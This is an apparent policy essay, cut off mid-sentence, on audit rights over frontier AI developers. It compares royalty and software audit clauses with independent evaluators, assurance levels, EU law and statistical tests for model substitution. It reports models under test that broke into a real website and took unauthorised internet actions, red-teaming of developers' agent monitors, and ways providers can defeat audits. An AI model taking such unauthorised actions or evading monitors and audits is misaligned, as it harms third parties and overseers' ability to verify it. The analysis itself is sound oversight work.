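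The largest companies can negotiate audits that cover a counterparty's deals with their rivals. Sony's 2011 contract with Spotify, which leaked in 2015, contained a most-favoured-nation clause, a promise that nobody else would get a better deal. GW Law (2015) notes that the clause concerned the advances Spotify paid for Sony's catalogue. These were $25 million over two years, with an option on a third year for another $17.5 million, according to The Fader's *This Contract Between Sony and Spotify Sheds Light* (2015). Sony could have an independent auditor check once a year that Spotify was keeping the promise. Using an outside auditor makes such a check possible without Sony reading its rivals' contracts. A small label whose catalogue Spotify could do without would be much less likely to get either the promise or the audit.

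A customer of an AI developer could ask for a most-favoured-nation clause covering inspection, which would entitle it to any access the developer gave another customer. Smaller customers with this clause would then benefit from what a large bank had negotiated. But the developer would have a new reason to refuse the bank, because it would have to offer the same access to every customer with the clause.

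Audit clauses reflect the position of the party that holds the audit right. Law Insider reproduces a contract that lets a software company audit a reseller that copies its product. Mills & Reeve's *They want it all… and they're probably entitled* describes the clause in the English tram case, where Transport for Greater Manchester, a public transport authority, was buying a system from Thales.

| Holder and auditee | When the holder could inspect | Time limit |
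| --- | --- | --- |
| Television producers and Disney | Once in 12 months, for up to 60 days | Producers must object within 24 months |
| Pixdene and Paddington | Once per two-year period, through a third-party auditor | None in the clause |
| Software company and its reseller | Every quarter, on five business days' notice | Reseller keeps records for seven years after the contract ends |
| Transport authority and Thales | On reasonable notice | Thales keeps records for 12 years |

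These contracts cover different businesses, so the comparison is rough. Still, the producers were successful and had highly regarded lawyers, yet they got weaker terms than a software company got from its reseller. The transport authority had a large order to offer and could settle the audit clause before placing it. A government department or bank choosing between AI developers is in a similar position until it signs, but a much worse one once it has built its systems around a single model.

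### How courts read unclear clauses

A clause that the parties have negotiated down may still leave much unsaid. The single sentence about audits in the Paddington contract led to ten disputed issues, which Clarke attributed to distrust between the two companies. English courts start from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context. They will add an unwritten term only if the contract would not work without it or if the term is too obvious to need stating. It isn't enough for the term to be fair or convenient.

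This approach gave Pixdene's auditor several powers that the clause did not mention. He could take copies, because otherwise he would have had to write his report in Paddington's data room and would have kept no record of his evidence. Paddington could choose the premises, within reason, but could not insist on supervising him there. It also had to show him relevant confidential material, which he could pass on to Pixdene to the extent needed to explain his findings.

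Paddington had wanted the right to redact whatever it considered irrelevant or confidential. Pixdene complained that Paddington had already redacted what certain invoices were for, while deducting those invoices from the income they shared. Nobody could then tell whether the work concerned merchandise or something else, such as films. The judge allowed Paddington to redact only legally privileged material, such as advice from lawyers, and relied on the auditor's professional duties to protect everything else.

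The two companies also disagreed about papers held by Copyrights Group, the firm that licensed the merchandise. Clarke held that Paddington's "business records" included documents it had a right to demand from others. Paddington's contract with Copyrights entitled it to the firm's accounts, so Pixdene could inspect Copyrights' royalty audits if they were relevant to the merchandise royalties. It could not inspect some quarterly trade mark reports, because it had not shown that Paddington had a right to demand them. What the holder of an audit right can inspect may therefore depend on contracts it did not negotiate. If an AI developer paid an outside firm to test its models but took no right to the raw results, the holder could have no right to see them either.

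In the tram case, the court went further in the holder's favour, under a wider clause. Thales had claimed extra money and time, and the authority asked for documents to understand and review those claims. Thales refused to provide much of what the authority wanted, according to Fenwick Elliott's *Transport for Greater Manchester v Thales Transport & Security Ltd*. Travers Smith report that the court upheld the great majority of the requests, including those for relevant board minutes of companies in the Thales group. Thales objected that some of the material was commercially sensitive, but the court thought the authority's duty of confidentiality gave it enough protection.

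In both cases the court tied access to the purpose stated in the clause and would not allow a "fishing expedition". The wording of that purpose therefore matters as much as the list of documents. If a contract lets a customer verify that an AI developer meets its security obligations, the customer will have difficulty demanding the results of a test for deception. English courts have been fairly generous about the practical details that make an audit work, but they will not broaden a narrow purpose that the holder of the audit right has agreed to.

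### When the stronger party does the auditing

In software licensing, the company with more power usually holds the audit right. A customer that installs software on its own computers can easily make more copies than it has paid for without the vendor seeing. Vendors therefore have good reason to check, and audits do find unlicensed use, much of it accidental. Garrou and Maynard (2023), in *Adventures in Audits, Part One*, mention servers that let in too many people, and companies that relied on a predecessor's licence without realising that it could not be transferred.

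The vendor then uses the audit findings to begin a sale. Garrou and Maynard, who practise at a law firm, quote a standard licence that charges for excess use at the vendor's "then-current rates", even if the customer originally negotiated a discount. Other vendors reserve the right to decide whether the customer has broken the terms and how much it owes. They send an invoice, and a customer that doesn't pay within 30 days is in breach of the whole licensing arrangement. A company that runs its factories on the software can hardly risk that, even if it thinks the invoice is wrong.

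Some vendors have planned for income from audits. According to ACC Docket, Attachmate set its compliance managers a $100 million sales quota covering four vendors under common ownership. Many vendors watch for mergers and audit the merged companies, whose licences are likely to be in disorder. Customers can contest claims if they have the money. When Phoenix Technologies claimed over $100 million from VMware for alleged overuse, a jury found VMware not liable.

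The German vendor SAP's dispute with the drinks company Diageo shows how large a claim can be. Diageo had used SAP's software since 2004 to manage its manufacturing, stock and finances. RPC's *Software licensing* (2017) explains that the fees depended on the number of "Named Users", and that Diageo had paid between £50 million and £61 million by November 2015. Diageo had also connected two other systems, Gen2 and Connect, which exchanged information with SAP's software through another SAP product. SAP argued that the people using those systems were indirectly using its software, and claimed another £54,503,578, about as much as Diageo had paid in the previous eleven years.

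An English court ruled for SAP on liability in February 2017 but did not decide the amount owed, according to RPC's *Licensees beware*. The lawyer Barry Sookman called the decision questionable in *SAP wins major lawsuit based on indirect use and named user license* (2017). The dispute was over what counted as use, so the case is evidence of what a vendor can demand once it learns, through an audit or otherwise, how a customer has arranged its systems. A customer facing a claim of that size has a strong incentive to buy more software instead of going to court.

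Experience in the software industry therefore gives AI developers a fair reason to be wary of granting audit rights to large customers, who might threaten an inspection to get a lower price. ACC Docket recommends three protections to software customers that would address most of that worry: a defined subject, an auditor with no stake in the result, and a ban on using the findings for anything else. But developers who run a model on their own computers and sell access to it have the information advantage that software customers used to have. They can record how each customer uses the model, while the customer can't see how the developer tests, changes or secures it.

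## The case for independent evaluators

Supporters of independent evaluators say that people have more reason to trust an outsider with no stake in the result. A software vendor that audits a customer often hopes to sell it more licences, and a developer that tests its own model hopes to release it. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, complained in a speech reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". She argued that outsiders could examine models more deeply and more independently.

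METR, a non-profit that studies what AI models can do without human help, is a good example of an evaluator with the necessary expertise. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Few banks or hospitals employ anyone who could do this work. METR also has no obvious stake in the results. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, although it makes significant use of free access to their models.

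Evaluators also claim a duty to the public. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, which announces the launch of a network of evaluation organisations, describes the network's members as "working in the public interest". A hospital that audits a developer, by contrast, wants to know whether the model is safe for its own patients, and it may have promised to keep the answer confidential. This difference in purpose is real, but no one could easily enforce the evaluators' duty in law, because an evaluator with inside access normally has a contract with the developer, not with the public.

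Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor who works with several developers can spot a shared weakness and pass on the best remedy. Thousands of customers could rely on the same audit instead of each trying to investigate. Brundage and colleagues would have governments supervise the auditors but not do most of the auditing, both to avoid giving any single institution too much power over AI and because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists.

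### Auditing the whole company

Their own proposal for such audits is the most detailed. They define frontier AI auditing as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The proposal covers developers that keep their model weights private and whose models are no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or sabotage of models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

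Checking a developer's claims and evaluating its practices can give different results, since a developer may honestly describe weak safeguards. An auditor can also draw the wrong conclusion about a company from a correct assessment of one of its models, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A developer usually has many models, and its public one may be much better controlled than an internal version with wider permissions. The public model can also become riskier if the developer relaxes a filter or connects it to a new tool. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it as part of an agent that splits the task into many steps. Or the developer may protect its public service well but leave the servers that store the weights exposed, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards.

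They therefore want auditors to examine the developer's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. METR (2026) reached a similar view after assessing how four companies used AI internally. For the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, METR found periodically assessing a company much more promising than assessing a single model at release. An audit clause that covered only "the model" would miss most of this, and judging by the Paddington and tram cases, an English court would probably not widen it.

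### Four levels of assurance

An audit of a whole company could take weeks or go on indefinitely, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence a finding deserves. The feasibility dates and costs are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible when | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
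| AAL-1, limited | Inputs and outputs of several versions of one system, its reasoning text, some internal documents and key staff | Most of what the company says about itself, including that it has disclosed all relevant systems | Already | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, records of decisions and incidents, staff across several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment | About $1 million or more |
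| AAL-3, high | All models' internals, training data, continuous monitoring, any system, decision or relevant employee | That nobody has compromised the monitoring or the hardware, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware tests and unannounced inspections by several separate teams | That no one has invented a wholly new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment | Several million dollars a year |

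"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It lists as one of the first AAL-1 audits METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor would also rerun a sample of the developer's own tests and check that the model being examined was the one on sale. These checks could expose a developer that had published only its favourable results.

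The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. An auditor at the lower levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss a determined fraud. Royalty auditors have the same difficulty with sales that a label leaves out of its books, so they want the factory's manufacturing records. The nearest equivalent in AI is compute accounting, which tracks how a developer used its chips. Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so if the chips were busy for a month and no known project explains it, the auditor has a reason to ask about an undisclosed model. Brundage and colleagues admit that compute accounting is technically hard to do well, so an evaluator with a right to an AAL-3 audit might not yet be able to carry one out.

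Even the cheapest level of audit costs several times as much as a typical royalty audit, and it brings in no royalties to cover that cost. A right to audit is therefore worth little to an evaluator without funding.

### The terms evaluators work under now

An evaluator's contract with a developer is usually confidential. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is a rare exception, because it includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. One excerpt calls the evaluator a "Supplier" and requires OpenAI's written approval before the evaluator publishes or discloses its work. Another treats the evaluator's own work, and the terms of the contract, as OpenAI's confidential information. But a further excerpt exempts academic research on models that are already public, and ends most duties of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets.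 Some of the most important tests use versions the public never gets, such as a model with its safeguards removed, and the exemption probably would not cover them.

OpenAI says that it reviews evaluators' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that it never makes payment depend on results. METR (2025) describes one such review, of its assessment of how OpenAI estimated the worst that somebody could do with gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI was about to release. The review led to one material edit and did not alter METR's conclusions. The edit deleted a passage that compared an early draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version to show how OpenAI had responded to METR's request for clearer risk thresholds. OpenAI considers drafts confidential, which is fairly ordinary for a company, but the deletion removed evidence of how an auditee had responded to criticism.

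In that case OpenAI seems to have made little use of its veto. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has ever used the veto to suppress a bad result, because the same contract could stop the evaluator from disclosing this. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, OpenAI also said that it had the final say over what its system cards include from an evaluator's report.

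METR obtained better terms for a pilot in early 2026 that examined the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies could not veto the public report and saw a draft only a week before publication. But they could redact non-public information about themselves, and METR promised to mention a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also leave without explanation before approving the use of its information. Disney could delay an audit for months, but it had no right to cancel one and keep the cancellation secret.

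METR was unusually frank about how the need to stay on good terms with the companies affected its work. It kept a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness makes them easier to believe. But the ability to compare developers is one of the main attractions of a shared evaluator, and METR felt it had to avoid such comparisons.

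Developers still decide when outside scrutiny is worthwhile. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, supports third-party assessments "where appropriate". When METR and Redwood investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI's models in 2026, OpenAI "dictated the terms of the audit", according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) citing The New York Times.

### Testing without an invitation

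Evaluators who can't get a contract can test public products, but the developer's terms of service may forbid it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) reported that companies often claimed in their documents to support independent research without explaining which tests would break the rules. OpenAI was often lax in enforcing its policy, but many researchers were still wary of testing its models. An artist's finding that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem" showed companies how damaging such work might be. The paper found that some had begun using their terms to deter it, particularly on copyright.

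A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects people who follow certain rules from punishment. Some companies already offered one to researchers looking for security flaws, but not to those studying other harms. Brundage and colleagues want a broader version that would prevent lawsuits and account suspensions. To qualify, a researcher would have to test under disclosed rules, report problems responsibly and avoid taking or misusing sensitive information. Developers could promise most of this on their websites without waiting for legislation.

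Auditors with full access may need legal protection too. A developer whose share price fell after a critical report could sue the auditor, which would usually have far less money to fight the case. Some auditors might therefore refuse to examine the riskiest systems. But protection could also let a careless auditor approve an unsafe model and leave nobody liable for the harm, so Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established practice.

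Protecting people who test systems they can already access is a good reform, and it would place little burden on developers. But it would not entitle those testers to see any internal logs.

### Who checks the evaluators

Evaluators can cause harm themselves. In July 2026 Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, ran a hacking exercise that was supposed to have no internet connection. OpenAI (2026) reports that somebody had misconfigured the environment, and that the fictional target had the same name as a real website. The model broke into the real website. The same month, models under test at the UK government's AI Security Institute also took unauthorised actions on the internet. METR has disclosed two security incidents of its own from 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

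OpenAI responded by promising to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and when it lets evaluators lower a model's safeguards. That is sensible, because a developer shouldn't hand a dangerous system to a tester that can't contain it. But it also means that the developer supervises its own auditor and could cite safety to avoid an awkward test.

Third-party accreditation would answer part of this objection. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification for auditors, with additional qualifications in fields such as biosecurity. They would also create a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The new body would set standards, inspect audits, and fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. Several governments might appoint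 its board, with many members from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

The AI Evaluator Forum recommends its standard, AEF-1, as a baseline for contracts between developers and evaluators. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer, and forbids payment that depends on results. It also calls for evaluators to choose their own methods, and covers disclosure of limits on their access and on what they can publish. These disclosures would at least let readers see when a developer had tightly restricted an evaluator. But AEF-1 is a standard for evaluators, and it can't oblige developers to sign contracts that meet it.

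The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which brings together nine countries and the European Union, has also published best practices for third-party evaluators. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offers advice that the company hopes will inform emerging standards. OpenAI's technical experience is useful, but audited companies shouldn't have the final say on what counts as a good audit.

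Legislators have proposed writing accreditation into law. In July 2026, a bipartisan group in the US House introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo security audits, with the Commerce Department accrediting the auditors, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). California's legislature has advanced its own bill on independent verification organisations, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*.

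### Whether there are enough of them

The Frontier Model Forum calls the supply of outside evaluators "relatively nascent". Developers benefit from saying so, but Brundage and colleagues, who want many more audits, also worry about a shortage. Many people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. The proposal would bar a lead auditor from holding shares in the company under audit. Other team members could keep their shares if they disclosed them, because excluding every shareholder might leave too few experts.

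AI auditors also have very few potential clients. In other industries, a common test of independence is whether one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees. An auditor that divided its work equally among only six developers would get about 17 per cent of its fees from each. It could lower that share by taking on smaller AI companies or other work, or regulators could accept a higher limit.

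Brundage and colleagues would expand the supply of evaluators by training academics and by letting a lead auditor hire specialists from several firms. Money may be easier to find than people, at least for METR, the best-known evaluator, which raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. Donors can stop giving, though, and a proposal published by Tech Policy Press would have developers pay into a common fund instead. More evaluators would not necessarily mean more access. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, expects developers' tighter security to make outside evaluation harder.

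### Who would grant the right

METR has long argued that evaluators need more than developers' goodwill. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal and calls for "formal arrangements and access commitments". A developer would want to know what it would get in return for such commitments.

Brundage and colleagues list reasonable benefits of an audit. It can find a fault before it becomes an expensive incident, reassure cautious customers, help a developer win government contracts and provide evidence of care if somebody sues. But an evaluator invited by the developer can provide nearly all of these benefits, so they support having an audit much more strongly than they support letting an outsider demand one.

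The best reply is that an audit is more convincing if the developer could not have stopped it. A customer who knows that a company could have withdrawn from an audit that was going badly should give it less credit for a good result. A developer with strong safeguards might therefore gain by giving up its veto. But it would take on burdens that a less careful rival could avoid, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that market pressure alone would make every developer take part.

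Evaluators are therefore better placed to carry out audits than to obtain the right to conduct them, and their most realistic route to auditing a developer is through someone with more leverage. A government could refuse to buy a model unless an accredited evaluator had audited the developer at a stated assurance level. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony after a serious incident and bring in evaluators such as METR to help.

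A bank could do something similar by contract if it were willing to bargain on an evaluator's behalf. Accreditation would make the English law on third-party rights easier to use, because "any evaluator accredited for security audits" is a much clearer class of beneficiary than "any independent expert". Such contracts would not cover a developer such as Safe Superintelligence, which Brundage and colleagues cite as a company that may not prioritise selling to businesses or releasing its systems at all.

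## The case for customers and other contract partners

Customers have a contract with the developer and money that the developer wants, which independent evaluators mostly lack. They also bear losses when a model fails. If a hospital's AI supplier leaks patient records, the hospital has to answer to the patients and the regulator, whoever was at fault. Customers can also take their business elsewhere. Pixdene could get its share of the merchandising income only from Paddington, but a bank that distrusts one developer can often buy a model from another. The first developer then loses revenue without a court having to decide who was right.

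Many customers depend on models that somebody else runs. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 75 per cent of responding financial firms already used AI. About a third of the uses involved outside suppliers.

### What developers' standard terms allow

Large developers already give business customers a right to audit. It is in the data processing addendum, the part of the contract that deals with personal information, and covers little beyond that. The table compares OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* and Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*. Google sells its Gemini models to businesses through Google Cloud.

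| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the customer may check | Whether OpenAI processes personal data as the addendum requires | Relevant controls, and compliance with the addendum | Compliance with the addendum |
| When it may inspect | Only as far as data protection law requires | On written request | Only if privacy law requires it |
| How often | Once a year | Once in 12 months, unless there are signs of non-compliance or a regulator requires more | No limit in the general terms |
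| Notice | A "reasonable written request" | The two sides agree a start date | The two sides agree a start date |
| Who pays | The customer | The customer, in many cases including Anthropic's own costs | The customer pays its auditor, and Google may charge a fee based on its costs |
| Certification substitute | A summary of audit reports, where the law permits | Reports are available, but the customer may still inspect | Reports are enough unless privacy law requires an inspection |
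| Use of the findings | They are OpenAI's confidential information | Only to satisfy regulators or confirm compliance | The two sides agree confidentiality controls in advance |

A certification substitute is a report or certificate from the developer's own auditor that stands in for the customer's inspection. The usual substitute is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. Google Cloud's terms describe reading such reports and certificates as one way for a customer to "conduct an audit". There is a fair argument for substitutes, since thousands of customers can't each send a team to the same data centre, and every visit is a security risk to the other customers. But the customer doesn't choose the auditor or have a say in what the auditor examines.

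On paper, Anthropic gives customers the strongest audit right of the three, because the right does not depend on privacy law. Suppose a chip designer submits valuable circuit diagrams to a model. The diagrams contain no personal data, so the designer would probably have no right under these addenda to inspect OpenAI or Google Cloud. But it could apparently check whether Anthropic had kept its security promises, because those cover everything a customer submits.

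The right is still weaker than it looks. Anthropic and Google Cloud both require the two sides to agree on an audit's scope and duration before it starts, and neither sets a deadline for agreeing. Disney took ten months to send a confidentiality agreement to the *Home Improvement* auditors, and nothing in these terms would prevent a similar delay. Anthropic and Google Cloud also have the customer agree in advance that the listed security measures are appropriate. An auditor could report that the developer had not followed those measures, but the customer would struggle to complain that they were too weak. None of the three addenda makes the developer pay for an audit that finds a breach, as royalty contracts often do. Anthropic comes closest, by promising not to charge for its own time when the audit follows a security breach.

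Some OpenAI products come with weaker audit rights than others. The *ChatGPT Sites Data Processing Addendum* allows an audit only if the customer has "reasonable grounds to suspect" a failure and the law grants a right of audit. Even then, the customer first gets a summary of audit reports. Meat Loaf got his grounds for suspicion from SoundScan's independent count of record sales, but nobody keeps an independent count of how often an AI company mishandles data. Most customers would therefore have no grounds until after a leak.

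### What European law adds

These clauses resemble each other because Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them. When a company has a supplier process personal data on its behalf, their contract must require the supplier to demonstrate its compliance and allow audits, including inspections, by the company or an auditor it appoints. Article 28 does not specify how often audits may happen or who pays for them, so suppliers' lawyers have written those terms. *Audit Rights*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, observes that large AI providers commonly meet the audit requirement with certificates instead of direct inspections.

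Financial firms get much stronger audit rights from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation meant to keep banks, insurers and similar firms running when their technology fails. Contracts for technology services that support a "critical or important" function must give the firm "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". The firm may use its own staff or appoint someone else, and its regulator gets the same rights. They may copy relevant documents on site if the documents are critical to the supplier's operations, and no other contract term may limit these rights. A model that a bank uses over the internet would very probably count as a technology service, but whether it supports a critical function depends on what the bank uses it for.

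DORA requires the audit clause and also strengthens banks' bargaining position. A technology supplier can't avoid the clause by choosing a different European bank, because each of them needs it before signing. DORA also makes a bank's threat to leave more believable. The bank must be able to terminate the contract for a significant breach or for proven weaknesses in how the supplier manages its technology risks. For critical functions, the bank must also have a tested plan for moving elsewhere, and the contract must require the supplier to keep the service going during the move. Without such a plan, a bank that had built its systems around one model could find a serious fault and be unable to do anything about it.

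Someone who submitted a question to EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, called the word "unrestricted" "very troublesome" and thought it seemed to contradict a separate law. DORA does allow some flexibility, which seems sensible for a shared computer system. The parties can agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect the rights of other clients, and the firm must decide in advance, based on risk, how often it will audit and what it will examine. But a yearly check of data handling, which the developer may replace with a summary, falls well short of what DORA describes, so a European bank would need extra terms before it relied on a frontier model for anything critical.

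A supplier may offer those terms only to customers that the law protects. Microsoft's *DORA-Finanzdienstleistungen-Addendum* (2024), a German version of its supplement for financial firms, applies only to the extent that DORA covers the customer and requires the term. A hospital or a newspaper buying the same service would get nothing from it. This is strong evidence that customers get the broad audit right more because of the law than because of the money they spend.

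### Sharing one audit

Most banks could not examine a frontier developer alone, even if they had an unrestricted right to do so. When a service is technically complex, DORA requires the firm to verify that its auditors, or a pool of auditors, have the skills for the job. The detailed rules in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* list pooled audits as an accepted method "where appropriate", alongside a firm's own audit or one by an appointed third party.

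Pooling audits would greatly reduce the cost to each customer. The midpoint of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for their lowest level of audit is $450,000. If fifteen banks split that bill, each would pay $30,000, less than the University of California pays for a typical royalty audit. The developer would also face one inspection instead of fifteen.

DORA sets out one kind of pooling in more detail, for threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attackers against systems in live use. Larger financial firms selected by their regulators must run one at least every three years. Because a simulated attack on a shared supplier could disrupt customers outside the financial sector or expose their data, the firm and the supplier may agree that the supplier will hire an outside tester. The tester then works under the direction of one designated financial firm, on behalf of several.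 Banks could copy this arrangement for an AI audit. A developer worried about giving outsiders access to its systems could hire the tester itself, but a bank would decide what to test.

Before an audit began, a group of banks would need to negotiate a right to share the findings among themselves. OpenAI's standard terms make the results of a customer's audit OpenAI's confidential information, and Anthropic's restrict what the customer can use the results for.

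### What these audits leave out

An auditor working under a data processing addendum could check whether a developer encrypted a hospital's files or deleted them on time, but would have no authority to check whether the model gives worse advice to some patients, hides its mistakes or could help somebody make a weapon.

DORA, a law about banks' computer systems, is broader but has a similar focus. Its contract terms cover availability, security, continuity and data integrity. The tests it suggests for a firm's systems include vulnerability scans, source code reviews and performance tests, but not tests for deception or dangerous capabilities.

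A bank could extend its audit right under DORA by writing targets for the model's behaviour into the contract. DORA ties the audit right to a right to monitor the supplier's performance, and it requires the contract to contain "precise quantitative and qualitative performance targets". The bank might specify the model version, a maximum rate of invented account details and a notice period before the developer changes a safeguard. The audit right should then cover the records behind those targets. The developer doesn't have to accept them, but a bank that doesn't ask for them will have an unrestricted audit right that doesn't cover how the model behaves.

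### Checking which model answers

A customer could use audit rights to check that it gets the model it pays for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes *model substitution* as the covert use of a different model from the one the provider advertised and billed for. A provider might do this to save money, and a customer who sees only the model's text may not be able to tell. Substitution also matters for safety, because an evaluation of one model is of little use to someone using another.

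The clearest evidence of apparent model substitution concerns unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers and tested three of them closely. Of 24 model endpoints, the addresses to which a customer's software sends requests, 11 failed an identity test and three more deviated substantially from the official model. One Google model answered about 84 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. The paper notes that a matching fingerprint supports a claim of substitution but does not prove it. The findings do not show that a frontier developer has switched models on its own customers.

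#### Comparing the answers

The simplest check is to send the same prompts to the service and to a copy of the model that the auditor trusts. Because a model's output is partly random, the answers won't match word for word, and the auditor has to compare them statistically. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduced a version that needs only one answer from the service for each prompt. The auditor generates many answers from the trusted copy and ranks the service's answer among them by score. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so if the ranks cluster over many prompts, the models probably differ.

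Honest providers also alter a model's output, which makes the comparison much harder. They change the temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are), discourage repetition, or add standing instructions of their own. An auditor who ignores this will accuse honest companies. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) recalibrated the rank test and an older test in *API-TAIL* to allow for these changes. With 200 requests, neither test could detect a provider that sent 10 per cent of short requests to a substitute model.

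Their own method also uses only the returned text, but it needs the weights of the claimed model. The auditor runs each answer through that model and records the probability, *q*, that it assigns to each successive token (a word or piece of a word). The surprise at a token is −log *q*. From each token's surprise, the auditor subtracts the average surprise expected under the model, then adds up the differences over the whole answer and divides by the standard deviation of the total to get a score, *z*. If the expected surprise for an answer is 60 with a standard deviation of 5, and the actual surprise is 80, then *z* is 4.

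The auditor next finds the single temperature at which the batch's scores balance out around zero. This removes most of the effect of legitimate settings, which shift all the answers together, but a substitute model still produces a few answers that are odd at any temperature. Finally, the auditor counts the answers that score above 3. The service fails the test if there are more than the claimed model would be likely to produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

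Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 apparently honest endpoints serving two models with public weights, and the test raised a false alarm in at most 6.9 per cent of simulated audits of any one endpoint. In 13 of 16 settings, 200 requests were enough to detect a substitution at least 69 per cent of the time when 10 per cent of answers came from another model. An audit cost less than 16 cents in provider charges and took a few minutes on one chip. But the test did poorly on one of the changes a customer would most like to detect, an unannounced return to an older version. When the substitute was the same model's previous release, running on its developer's own platform, the test detected it in at most 7 per cent of audits with long answers, even if a quarter of the answers came from the old release.

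A failed test also doesn't establish fraud. One endpoint that openly added its own instructions failed 79 per cent of the short-answer audits and 99 per cent of the long-answer ones. Endpoints serving heavily compressed versions of the model passed the short-answer audits, though some customers would consider those versions a different product. A contract that promises "the same model" therefore needs to specify whether compression and added instructions count as a change.

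Customers of a closed model have a more basic problem because they have no trusted copy to compare it with. A reseller's customer can use the developer's official service as a substitute. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) does this for 16 models, including versions of Claude and GPT, by fingerprinting each from a reference endpoint. The developer's own customers can't do the same, because the official service is what they need to check. They can compare this month's answers with last month's to show that something changed, but they can't show that either version was the one promised.

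Customers that use models as agents can check what a model does as well as what it writes. *AgentProv* (2026) puts a model in situations where it has to pick a software tool and compares its pattern of choices with a trusted reference. The test detected when one model was switched for another in all 630 pairs it tried, but it can't be used without a trusted reference.

#### Comparing the probabilities

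Some services return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the text. These probabilities give an auditor more information than the text alone, because the auditor can compare them directly with those from a trusted copy instead of inferring them from many random answers.

The service usually reveals probabilities for only the most likely tokens, often the top 20. Substitution tends to show up in words to which the claimed model gives a very low probability, which are further down the list. When Mei and colleagues restricted their scoring to the top 20, the chance of catching one substitute in long answers fell from 69 to 8 per cent, although the restriction made no difference with short ones. A provider can also stop supplying the probabilities, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* counts limiting disclosure among the ways to frustrate an auditor. It also lists ways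 to defeat simple comparisons of text, such as substituting at random or treating test questions differently from ordinary ones. A customer would do well to hide its test questions among its normal traffic.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that customers and outside auditors typically see a fixed interface and cannot control sampling or access the logs. Methods that rely only on output often perform poorly against realistic attempts to evade them.

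#### Asking the hardware

Hardware attestation would replace the statistics with a signed statement from a chip. Zhang and colleagues note that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* evaluated trusted execution environments for this purpose. These are sealed areas of a processor, designed so that even the owner of the computer can't secretly alter what runs inside. In outline, the check has four steps:

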